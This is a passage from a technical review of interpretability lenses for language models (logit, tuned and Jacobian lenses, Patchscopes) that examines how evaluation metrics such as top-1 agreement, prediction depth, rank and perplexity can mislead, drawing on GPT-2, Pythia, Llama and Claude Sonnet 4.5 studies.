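For the token after next, the trained prompt reached a precision at 1 of more than 48 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent for a baseline built from counts of token pairs in 900,000 documents. The baseline is a better comparison than another lens because it shows how accurately one can predict the token without reading the hidden state.

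Two features of the design raise the 48 per cent. First, Pal and colleagues tested only at positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which selects predictable text. Precision also rose with the model's confidence, from 26 per cent where confidence was below 0.3 to 95 per cent where it was above 0.9, so the average depends heavily on the mix of positions. Second, the transplant methods add the intervening tokens to the prompt. When the task is to predict "York", the model receives "New" as well as the transplanted state, whereas the linear maps receive only the state. The methods are therefore not compared on equal terms, even though they are scored with the same metric.

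Their results also depended on the target token. Precision for the next token peaked at the last layer, but precision for the tokens after it peaked in the middle layers. A researcher who scored only the next token would conclude that the middle layers were less informative overall.

### Prediction depth

Top-1 agreement can also describe a prompt instead of a lens. Prediction depth is the layer after which the top token stops changing:

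$$\mathrm{depth}(x)=\min\{\ell:\ \arg\max_v q_k(v)=\arg\max_v p(v)\ \text{for all } k\ge\ell\},$$

where $q_k$ is the lens's distribution at layer $k$. The idea is that easy prompts settle early and hard ones late.

Belrose and colleagues checked this against a separate measure of difficulty, the point in training after which the model's answer to an example no longer changes. They found that point for every question in eleven multiple-choice tasks, using 143 saved versions of Pythia 12B, an open model. They then computed prediction depth in the finished model with both the tuned lens and the logit lens. If depth measures difficulty, answers that settle late in training should also settle in late layers. The table gives the rank correlation between the two measures for six of the tasks.

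| Task | What the model must decide | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA | Which of two everyday procedures works | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| WinoGrande | Which of two nouns fits a blank | 0.517 | 0.537 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.395 | 0.435 |
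| RTE | The same, from a smaller dataset | 0.156 | 0.347 |

The tuned lens gave a positive correlation on all eleven tasks and a higher one than the logit lens on eight of them. The logit lens did better on MNLI, RTE and WinoGrande. The correlations average 0.49 for the tuned lens and 0.32 for the logit lens, but most of the gap comes from QQP and QNLI. Without those two tasks, the averages are 0.49 and 0.44. The tuned lens is more dependable here because it never fails outright, but the two lenses are fairly close on most tasks.

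The correlation can appear even when the model is usually wrong. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, Pythia 12B answered only 21.4 per cent correctly, yet the correlation for the tuned lens was still 0.498. Some of the correlation could come from a default answer, such as "yes" to every question, that a model learns early in training and that also appears in its early layers. When the model departs from the default, its answer would then appear later both in training and in the layers, even if those examples weren't harder in any interesting sense.

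Prediction depth also depends on the lens as much as on the model. A lens that guesses the probable output from early layers makes every prompt look shallow, even if most of the model's computation is still to come. And because the definition requires the top token to stay the same from that depth onward, a single flip between two nearly tied tokens at layer 47 of 48 gives a depth of 48, even if the top token never changed in the first 46 layers.

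### How common tokens raise a rank score

The constant lens, which ignores the hidden state, can get a good rank score by listing the most common tokens first. If 100 tokens account for half of the model's top predictions, the lens gives the model's top token a median rank of 100 or better in a vocabulary of 50,257.

The 2026 LessWrong post that concluded the Jacobian lens fails on GPT-2 ran into this problem and documented it well. It compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on 60 prompts not used for fitting, using GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The main score was the median rank of the model's own next token at each layer. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers. Its median rank was in the thousands in early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. On GPT-2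 medium, the Jacobian lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers, and at the other layer the two differed by one place.

A rank of 43 at the very first layer should arouse suspicion, because at that point the hidden state holds little more than the current token. Part of the explanation is in GPT-2's last normalisation step, which both lenses share. After rescaling the hidden state to a standard vector $\hat h$, it multiplies each number by a learned factor, collected in $g$, and adds a learned constant vector $\beta$. If $w_v$ is the row of the unembedding for token $v$, the token's score is

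$$s(v)=w_v\cdot(g\odot\hat h)+w_v\cdot\beta.$$

The second term doesn't depend on the text. It adds a fixed amount to each token's score, and this amount had a reported correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency in a sample of 300,000 tokens. When a lens extracts little from the hidden state, the second term moves common tokens up the ranking, and the model often chooses a common token.

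Subtracting the bias term moved the logit lens at layer 0 from rank 43 to rank 910, and the Jacobian lens from 2,759 to 40,992. A random ordering would average about 25,000. Much of the logit lens's good rank at that layer therefore came from the bias, which is the same for every input, and without it the Jacobian lens did worse than random. The Jacobian lens still ranked worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, so the token frequency information in the bias distorted the ranks but did not determine which lens scored better.

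In another variant, it did decide the outcome. The author set all but the largest 1 per cent of the entries in the Jacobian matrix to zero, and the lens then won at 7 of 11 layers. But across the 60 prompts, this version ranked only nine different tokens first, all filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries traced back to two dimensions in which GPT-2's hidden states are known to take abnormally large values. A map built almost entirely on those dimensions would produce vectors pointing in nearly the same direction for any text, so its list of top tokens would hardly change.

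At seven layers, the logit lens had a worse median rank than a lens that produced almost nothing but filler, so the fact that it scored better than the full Jacobian lens at those layers doesn't show that it was reading the text well.

The author found the problem by looking at the tokens, and counting the distinct ones is a quick way to check for it. A stricter check would score each readout against the answer from a different prompt, because a lens that ignores its input scores as well on those answers as on the correct ones.

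### How much the GPT-2 test proves

The author, a self-described beginner, wrote the code with AI help, but the implementation passed two sensible checks. It reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced the Jacobian, and its gradients matched a direct measurement to within about one part in a million. A simple coding error is therefore an unlikely explanation.

A more serious objection is that both models are tiny by current standards, and the logit lens works unusually well on the GPT-2 family. The main metric also measures how well a lens matches the model's output, which the Jacobian lens does badly even in its inventors' own tests, so losing on this metric is little evidence about whether it finds intermediate concepts.

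The lens may also have been poorly fitted. The author used 30 text sequences, then 150, where the original lens used 1,000. The number of sequences alone probably doesn't explain the poor fit, since going from 30 to 150 changed almost nothing and Gurnee and colleagues got good results in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with as few as ten. The choice of positions mattered far more. When the author left the first 32 positions of each sequence out of the average, the mean of the early-layer median ranks improved from 8,320 to 408, though the lens still lost the comparison at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from excluding early positions in Sonnet 4.5, so a method that works there may need changing for GPT-2.

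The result on later tokens counts more against the Jacobian lens, because its map averages over effects on present and future positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the author scored both lenses on the tokens one to five positions ahead, and the Jacobian lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats at one position ahead to 7.3 at five. The Jacobian lens did not do relatively better at greater distances, although a lens built to show what the model may output later ought to.

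The Jacobian lens was very likely doing worse than a uniform guess. Giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability yields a surprise of $\ln 50{,}257$, or 10.8 nats. If the 8.5-nat gap between the lenses is a difference in average surprise, as the unit implies, the Jacobian lens could beat that only if the logit lens's own surprise were below 2.3 nats. The logit lens would then typically have to give a token five places ahead a probability of at least one in ten, which is hard to believe of GPT-2 small. Confident wrong answers can produce a score worse than uniform, though a lack of information alone can't. The abnormally large dimensions or the early positions could be responsible, since the author reports no future-token scores for the versions that left those out.

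The test is also stricter than the lens's definition. A high rank means the model is more disposed to output the word at some point, not necessarily exactly three tokens later. A fairer test would check whether the top-ranked words appear anywhere in the next fifty tokens more often than equally common words do. Until someone runs it on GPT-2, the future-token result remains evidence against the lens in small models, but it doesn't show that the lens's readouts there are uninformative.

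### When two lenses agree

If no single score is safe, one might check whether different lenses agree. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this to support its use of the logit lens. The paper studies when a model settles on an answer while writing out its reasoning. At each step, it reads the probability of the correct answer token through the logit lens and counts the model as committed if that probability is above 0.3.

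They then repeated the yes-or-no judgement with a tuned lens in four combinations of model and test. The two lenses agreed on 99.2 to 100 per cent of judgements. Agreement with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a different prompt and reads what the model writes next, was only 75.6 per cent at middle layers and 74.7 per cent at final layers, over 8,864 steps.

Two lenses can agree on 99.2 per cent of yes-or-no labels and still produce different outputs, because the label discards most of what a lens produces. Probabilities of 0.31 and 0.99 both count as "yes", and probabilities of 0.001 and 0.29 both count as "no". The label also ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so one lens could list the intermediate steps of a calculation and the other could list punctuation, and both would still be labelled "no" if the answer was absent.

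Two lenses can also agree often just because one label is rare. Suppose that in 1,000 steps both lenses give "no" 990 times and both give "yes" twice, and they differ on the other eight. They agree 99.2 per cent of the time, but on only two of the ten steps where at least one of them finds the answer. Li and colleagues don't report the share of "yes" judgements, so we can't tell how much this affects their figures. They also trained their tuned lens on only 30 examples, while Belrose and colleagues used about 65 million tokens. If it started from the identity map, as the original does, it may have stayed close to the logit lens.

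The logit lens and Patchscopes disagreed almost entirely in one direction. At middle layers, Patchscopes found the answer where the logit lens didn't on 24.4 per cent of steps, and the reverse never happened. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is a conservative estimator. But a lens that never detected the answer would produce the same pattern, and their layer-by-layer results show that the answer's probability often stays low until it rises sharply near the end of the network. The logit lens may therefore look conservative at middle layers because it hardly ever detects anything there.

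The final-layer figure needs a different explanation, because the logit lens at that layer gives the model's own output. In the middle of a chain of reasoning, the next word is usually something like "so" or "then", and the answer has a low probability even if the model has already computed it. Neither method can serve as the standard for the other, because the logit lens tests whether the answer is about to appear, while Patchscopes tests whether the rest of the model can produce it from that hidden state in another setting. In the Patchscopes test, the remaining layers may compute part of the answer themselves.

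When Li and colleagues tested whether one token had passed one threshold, replacing the logit lens with their tuned lens made almost no difference. The choice of lens can matter much more when the whole vocabulary is compared. In the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found top-1 agreement near zero between every pair of the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses.

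## What does perplexity by layer add?

KL divergence and top-1 agreement both compare a lens's predictions with the model's final distribution, so the last layer gets a perfect score by definition. Perplexity compares the predictions with the actual text, so a lens at an intermediate layer can score better than the model's own final output.

Let $x_i$ be the token that actually comes next at position $i$, and $q_i$ the lens's distribution there. The average surprise over $N$ positions is the cross-entropy, and perplexity is its exponential:

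$$\mathrm{CE}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q_i(x_i),\qquad \mathrm{PPL}=e^{\mathrm{CE}}.$$

A perplexity of 8 corresponds to the average surprise of a fair choice among eight tokens. Guessing uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary gives 50,257.

Perplexity per token depends on how a model splits its text. If the total surprise of a passage is 600 nats, a model that splits it into 100 tokens has a perplexity of 403, and one that splits it into 150 has a perplexity of 55. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) applies the logit lens at every layer of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and avoids this problem by adding up the surprise of all the tokens in each word. This gives one value per word at each layer, however the model splits the word.

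### The text and the model as targets

Let $r$ be the true distribution of the next token in some context, $p$ the model's final distribution and $q$ the lens's. The expected cross-entropy of the lens splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_v r(v)\log q(v)=H(r)+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q).$$

If the model itself generated the text, by sampling from its full distribution, then $r=p$ and the cross-entropy is $H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. The entropy term is the same for every lens and every layer, so cross-entropy and KL rank lenses identically. On text from any other source, the lens's cross-entropy exceeds the model's by

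$$\mathrm{CE}(q)-\mathrm{CE}(p)=\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q)-\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p),$$

which can be negative. Suppose that token A follows a certain context 70 per cent of the time and token B 30 per cent, but the model considers them equally likely.

| | Token A | Token B | Perplexity on the text | KL(final ‖ lens), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.70 | 0.30 | | |
| Model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | |
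| Lens 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.84 | 0.087 |
| Lens 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |

Lens 1 has the better perplexity, but only Lens 2 matches the model's output exactly, including its error. Training a lens on the actual next token pushes it towards Lens 1, because the hidden state may identify the context well enough for the lens to learn the 70 per cent figure from the training data. Training on the model's output pushes it towards Lens 2, which is why Belrose and colleagues chose that target for the tuned lens.

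Perplexity alone can't show where Lens 1's figure came from. The lens may have learned it from the training text, or the layer may already favour A and later layers may make the prediction worse. A large model's final distribution is usually close to the true one on text like its training data, so the two targets differ little on such text. They should differ more for chat models scored on web text and for prompts that mislead the model.

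Some work uses the token that the model outputs as a third target. *LLM Microscope* (2025) computes cross-entropy against it at each layer, with both the logit lens and the tuned lens. If the model always outputs its most probable token, this score rewards overconfidence. When the model gives its top token a probability of 0.6, an exact copy of the final distribution scores 0.51 nats, while a lens that gives the same token 0.99 scores 0.01.

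### The 2023 perplexity curves

Belrose and colleagues plotted perplexity by depth for the Pythia models and for GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger open model with the same architecture and training data. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout, and its curves varied less from model to model. Its perplexity tended to fall smoothly with depth.

The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens is unsurprising. Both lenses were scored on held-out text of the kind the models were trained on. On such text, matching the model's predictions is nearly the same task as predicting the text, and only the tuned lens was trained to do it. The result shows that the training worked on new text, but it is weak evidence about whether the readouts describe the layers.

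They also tried learning a new unembedding for each layer, which has far more parameters than the tuned lens's square matrix. It needed more training steps and larger batches, and often ended with a worse perplexity. The perplexity measured at a layer is therefore only an upper limit on how hard the next token is to predict from that layer's hidden state, because a better-fitted lens might lower it.

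In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens tends to return the input token, and perplexity penalizes this especially heavily. In the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, the lens often gave that token a very high probability, although text seldom repeats a token immediately. If the lens leaves the true next token a probability of one in a million, the surprise is 13.8 nats, compared with 12.4 for a uniform guess over BLOOM's vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. Belrose and colleagues scored the logit lens and the tuned lens on BLOOM with and without the model's own last layer inserted before the unembedding, and the tuned lens had a much lower perplexity either way.

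Yet a lens that returns the input token may be accurate, since the hidden state probably still carries that token's identity. Perplexity penalizes this output because the token doesn't come next, and it would penalize a correctly identified intermediate concept for the same reason.

Logit-lens perplexity can also be high because of a few dimensions of the hidden state, which often vary far more than the rest. These dimensions are spread unevenly across layers. In Pythia 12B, two appear at layer 4. Belrose and colleagues warn that the perplexity can be misleadingly high if the logit lens's scores depend on whether these dimensions are present.

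### Testing a lens on another layer or another model

Cross-entropy can also show how similar two layers' coordinates are. Train a tuned lens on layer $\ell$, apply it to the hidden states of layer $\ell'$, and measure how much the loss increases:

$$T(\ell\to\ell')=\mathrm{CE}(\text{lens}_\ell\text{ on }h_{\ell'})-\mathrm{CE}(\text{lens}_\ell\text{ on }h_\ell).$$

Belrose and colleagues call this the transfer penalty. In Pythia 12B it was mostly low, especially between nearby layers. They compared the penalty with the similarity of the layers' covariance matrices, which record how strongly each pair of dimensions varies together across tokens. The rank correlation was −0.78, so lenses tended to transfer better between layers whose hidden states varied in similar ways.

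This supports the idea that coordinates drift gradually through the network, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Both quantities change with the distance between layers, so they would correlate even if covariance had no direct effect on transfer. The difference between the two directions of transfer is more informative. Penalties were higher when a lens from a layer with the two extreme dimensions was tested on a layer without them than in the opposite direction, plausibly because the lens relied on those dimensions.

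The transfer penalty also mixes the mismatch between lens and layer with the difference in how easy the two layers are to predict from. Suppose a lens trained on layer 10 has a loss of 3.0 nats there and 3.1 on layer 12, while layer 12's own lens has a loss of 2.8. The transfer penalty is only 0.1 nats, but on layer 12 the layer 10 lens does 0.3 nats worse than layer 12's own lens. Most of the mismatch is hidden because layer 12 is easier to predict from. Subtracting the loss of layer 12's own lens instead would isolate the mismatch better.

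A lens can also be used on a fine-tuned version of its model. Belrose and colleagues transferred a lens from LLaMA to Vicuna by keeping LLaMA's affine maps and using Vicuna's own unembedding. The transferred lens clearly beat the logit lens, and its extra KL on general text was at most 0.3 bits per byte. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte across 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models, compared with 0.95 for random pairs of the same model type and 2.2 for pairs of different types. The two studies use different models and texts, but a loss of 0.3 is not negligible next to the typical change from fine-tuning.

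### When an earlier layer beats the last

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for prompts on which a model's intermediate layers are more accurate than its output. They gave models labelled examples followed by a new item to classify. In the misleading prompts, the labels were consistently wrong; for example, every positive review might be labelled "negative". They tested eleven models on fourteen datasets and read each layer with the logit lens.

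Accuracy tended to rise with depth when the examples were correct, but when they were wrong it was similar through the early layers and then fell. In GPT-J, the two curves separated between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of three of the models before and after the later layers were removed.

| Model | Wrong examples, whole model | Wrong examples, later layers removed | Correct examples, whole model | Correct examples, later layers removed |
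|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only the ten-point gain in GPT-J is clearly larger than the error. Halawi and colleagues report gains in the other models too, including Llama 2 7B, where layer 19 beat the full model on all fourteen datasets.

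Removing the later layers and unembedding what is left is the same operation as applying the logit lens, so the table isn't independent evidence about the lens. Halawi and colleagues provide independent evidence in another experiment, where they removed only the attention in GPT-J's later layers and let the rest of those layers run. Accuracy with wrong examples rose to 47.6 per cent. Keeping the attention and removing the rest of those layers gave 38.0 per cent, almost no improvement. They then identified five attention heads (the units that bring in information from earlier positions) that copied wrong labels from similar examples. Removing those five closed 38.9 per cent of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples on average, although they had chosen the heads on a separate toy task.

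Belrose and colleagues repeated the test with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, where the logit lens is unusable. On SICK, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with wrong examples peaked at 40 to 45 per cent in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. The tuned lens was trained without the correct labels, so it can't have learned the task from them. But it had learned what the model usually outputs, which on ordinary text is more often the sensible label than a reversed one, and this could explain some of the early accuracy. The GPT-J attention experiment avoids this problem because it measures the model's own output.

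In the misleading prompts, the last layer probably still predicts the text better than the early layers do. If the text continued as it began, the next token would be the wrong label, and the last layer would have the lower perplexity. The early layers do better against the true label, apparently because the model hasn't yet processed the pattern of the examples. Halawi and colleagues also replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" and again labelled the examples wrongly. Early layers then did no better than chance, as one would expect if their accuracy came from the ordinary meaning of the label words.

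Correct examples give a cleaner comparison because the true label is also the natural continuation. With these examples, stopping at the layer where the curves separate still improved accuracy on most datasets in every model. Halawi and colleagues suggest that predicting text and performing the task may have somewhat different requirements. Their accuracy measure is also less strict than perplexity. For two labels, it counts a prediction as correct if the correct label is more probable than its own median across the dataset, which removes any constant preference for one label. A layer can therefore score well on this measure even when its raw probabilities, and so its perplexity, are poor.

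### Does a smooth curve mean gradual refinement?

Belrose and colleagues treat each layer as a small update to a running prediction of the next token, a view known as iterative inference. A trained lens can produce a smoothly falling perplexity curve even if the model has no running prediction, so such a curve is not direct support for this view.

A model could answer yes-or-no questions by collecting one independent clue per layer, storing each in its own dimension, and adding them up only in the last layer. A tuned lens at layer 10 would give a good guess, because the best guess from independent clues comes from adding their log-odds, and an affine map can do that. At layer 11, the lens would have another clue to add. Its perplexity would fall smoothly from layer to layer, even though the model computes no guess before the last layer.

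We may learn even less about the model from the start of the curve. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and the lens's advantage over the logit lens came only from the learned constant. They conclude that the lens doesn't use its input there. Tuned lenses normally start from the identity, so short training could also have left the matrix almost unchanged. Either way, the early advantage comes from learning which tokens are common, not from reading the hidden state.

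Averaging smooths the curve further. If every prediction jumped from poor to final in a single layer, but at different layers for different words, the average would still fall gradually. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used the tuned lens to find the layer at which the model's eventual output first ranked top. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, this was about layer 5 on average for words such as "the", and nearly layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Individual predictions can also reverse. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, applied the logit lens to questions about long sets of documents. When the relevant passage was in the middle, the correct token first ranked top at about the usual depth but took many more layers to settle there.

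The logit lens is not trained, so a training loss can't explain the shape of its curves, which are often less smooth in newer models. These studies compare its predictions with the model's final distribution, not with the text. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that in Llama 3.1 70B the KL began to fall only around the middle of the network. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) checked whether the lens's top three tokens included the model's final choice. In the audio model Kimi-Audio, they never did so before layer 19, and the rate rose sharply at layer 21. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate reached 40 per cent in the middle layers and climbed steadily from layer 21. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found a smoother pattern in protein models, which predict amino acids instead of words, with KL decreasing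 steadily towards the later layers.

A flat stretch in a logit-lens curve is ambiguous because the model may be refining a prediction in coordinates that the lens can't read. Large jumps between layers are ambiguous for the same reason. Across 50 models, *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* found a median KL divergence of 3.0 bits per byte between the logit-lens predictions of neighbouring layers, which is more than between models of different types. Much of that divergence may come from the lens decoding the layers incorrectly.

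Changing the model and measuring its real output gives better evidence. Belrose and colleagues deleted each of Pythia 6.9B's 32 layers in turn. Only the first was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised the model's perplexity. This fits the idea that most layers make small adjustments, but it would also fit a model with a lot of redundancy.

They also tested whether each layer's addition to the hidden state points in a direction that lowers the loss. The cosine between the addition and the gradient of the loss was negative at least 95 per cent of the time at every layer, as iterative inference predicts. Its absolute value never exceeded 0.05, but that is still far larger than random vectors of over eight million dimensions would give. The derivation behind the test computes each layer's loss by applying the final classifier directly to the hidden state, much as the logit lens does,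 so it still assumes that the layers share coordinates.

Csordás and colleagues located the refinement more precisely by skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the current prediction but had little effect on the computations of later layers. When they skipped layers only at earlier positions, skipping second-half layers hardly affected predictions at later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the first half of the model gathers and combines information, and the second half adjusts the output distribution. The change occurs at about the depth where the logit lens's KL starts to fall. Their main results use only ten maths problems, but layer skipping and the logit lens place the start of refinement at about the same depth, which is much stronger support than a smooth curve.

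*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* checked the tuned lens's trajectory in a similar way. The researchers took a hidden state from a sentiment question with the answer "positive" or "negative" and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a question with options A to D. The model still chose a letter when they inserted the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it at a late one. They used the first layer at which the valid options filled the tuned lens's top ranks to predict this changeover. The prediction worked well in GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but was too late in Llama 3 8B because "neutral", which wasn't an option, stayed near the top.

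## Why can a lens that predicts the output well misreport the layer?

Training a lens to match the model's output rewards it for using any helpful information in the hidden state, including information the model never uses. The lens can therefore predict the output well and still describe the layer wrongly. An example with only two numbers in the hidden state shows how.

### A two-number example

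Let the hidden state hold two numbers, $u$ and $s$, and let the model's final output be

$$y=u+z.$$

The model reads $u$ from this hidden state. Attention later brings in the other term, $z$, from an earlier position. The model never reads $s$, but $s$ correlates with $z$. For instance, $z$ might record that the passage is about cricket, and $s$ might record that the current word has a British spelling. Passages about cricket often use British spelling, so $s$ is a good predictor of $z$, but the model doesn't use $s$ because attention supplies $z$ directly.

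Suppose that all three numbers have mean 0 and variance 1, that $s$ and $z$ have a correlation of 0.8, and that $u$ is independent of both. A lens fitted by least squares chooses the weights that predict $y$ with the smallest average squared error. Its reading is $u+0.8s$, and its error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(z-0.8s)^2]=1-1.28+0.64=0.36.$$

A lens built from derivatives measures how much $y$ changes when one number in the hidden state changes and everything else, including the other positions, stays fixed. The derivative is 1 for $u$ and 0 for $s$, so the lens reads $u$. Its error equals the variance of $z$, which is 1.

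| | Reading | Mean squared error | Change in reading when $s$ rises by 1 | Change in output when $s$ rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted lens | $u+0.8s$ | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Derivative lens | $u$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted lens accounts for 82 per cent of the variance in the output and the derivative lens for only 50 per cent, so a prediction metric scores the fitted lens higher. But the fitted lens reports cricket at a layer where the model has not yet brought the topic to this position. A researcher who trusted it would conclude that the topic reaches this position several layers earlier than it does.

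More training data would not help, because 0.8 is the correct weight for predicting $y$. Testing on new text of the same kind would not reveal the problem, but testing on text in which spelling and topic were unrelated would, because the fitted lens's error would rise to 1.64 while the derivative lens's error would stay at 1.

### A constant that improves prediction

A fitted lens can also gain accuracy by adding a constant, which is the same for every input and so reads nothing from the layer. If $z$ averaged 2 instead of 0, a lens that read only $u$ would have an error of 5. Adding the constant 2 would cut the error to 1, and also adding $0.8s$ would cut it to 0.36, so most of the improvement would come from the constant.

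For example, in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens does because of its learned constant. In the first third of the model, Gurnee and colleagues compared the directions that the two lenses assign to each token, which depend on each lens's matrix and not on its constant. The average cosine similarity was about 0.9. When they removed the constant from the tuned lens, the KL divergence between the two readouts fell almost to zero.

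A cosine of 0.9 is still an angle of about 26 degrees, so the KL result is better evidence that the matrix does almost nothing. But the hidden state still passes through the lens, so only the improvement over the logit lens is independent of the input.

None of this favours the Jacobian lens at those depths. Its token directions there are nearly at right angles to those of the other two lenses, and Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful readouts from any of the three.

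### Running ahead in the middle layers

In the middle layers the tuned lens does use the hidden state, and the danger is more like the one in the two-number example. One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts requires the model to identify Mars first and then reach the answer, "red". The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38 per cent of the way through the model onwards, and "Mars" appears lower in its list at some layers.

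Gurnee and colleagues think that the tuned lens uses early signals to predict what kind of token the answer will be, then outputs the most likely token of that kind. If so, it can correctly output "red" at a layer that contains nothing about Mars, because red is a common colour. Similar prompts with less common colours as answers would test this. A lens that works this way would output a common colour until the model had computed the correct one.

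The same habit could hide a discovery about the model. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Llama 2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English, passes through English when neither the question nor the answer is in English. In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then gave a fifth French word for the model to translate. If the word was "fleur", the correct next token was 花 ("flower"). Wendler and colleagues used 139 single-token Chinese words whose English translations are also single tokens, so they could read the probability of each version directly from the lens.

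They applied the logit lens to models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the first half of the layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability, and the readout was close to uniform over the vocabulary. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle layers and then declined. The Chinese word's probability overtook it late and rose steeply in the last five layers. The pattern was the same in a fill-in-the-blank task and in tests in German, French and Russian. When the task was only to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese token's probability rose alongside the English one's.

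Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its training would "optimize away" the English stage. If the final distribution gives 花 nearly all the probability and a lens reads out "flower", giving 花 only 1 per cent, the KL divergence is about 4.6 nats. Training adjusts the lens to reduce that divergence, which moves its readout away from "flower". Barez and colleagues class both the logit lens and the tuned lens as estimates of the next token, but only the tuned lens has a training objective that penalises "flower".

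Wendler and colleagues predicted that a tuned lens would remove the English stage, but they did not train one to check. The result would depend on the training text. On English text, translating the idea of a flower into the word "flower" is correct. To remove the English stage, a lens would have to be trained on enough text in other languages to learn how the hidden state encodes the language of the answer. Gurnee and colleagues' comparison includes one relevant prompt, which calls for an answer in Chinese. The logit and Jacobian lenses both showed "opposite" and then "big" or "large" before the Chinese answer, while the tuned lens showed the Chinese answer and ranked "big" lower. This matches the prediction, although it is only one prompt.

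The English words in the logit lens also need careful interpretation. Nanda suggests that English tokens may have slightly longer unembedding vectors because they are more common, which would help them reach the top of a ranking. Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers work with abstract concepts that happen to lie closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones. They do not conclude that the model first writes an English answer and then translates it. A lens that replaced "flower" with 花 in the middle layers would have hidden the English tokens they were trying to explain.

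### Control tasks and the choice of target

Well before the tuned lens, researchers worried that trained readouts might add their own knowledge. At the time, the concern was about probes, which are small models trained to extract a labelled property from hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, which was to predict a tag assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

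| Probe | Part of speech, % correct | Random tags, % correct | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is the most accurate probe, but it learns an arbitrary list of tags almost as well as it learns grammar, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes each word's identity easier to read.

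Two papers question whether random tags are a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that extracts the property by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite, so it questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags.

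A control can instead target a shortcut that a researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will recover the answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control. The average gap was 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

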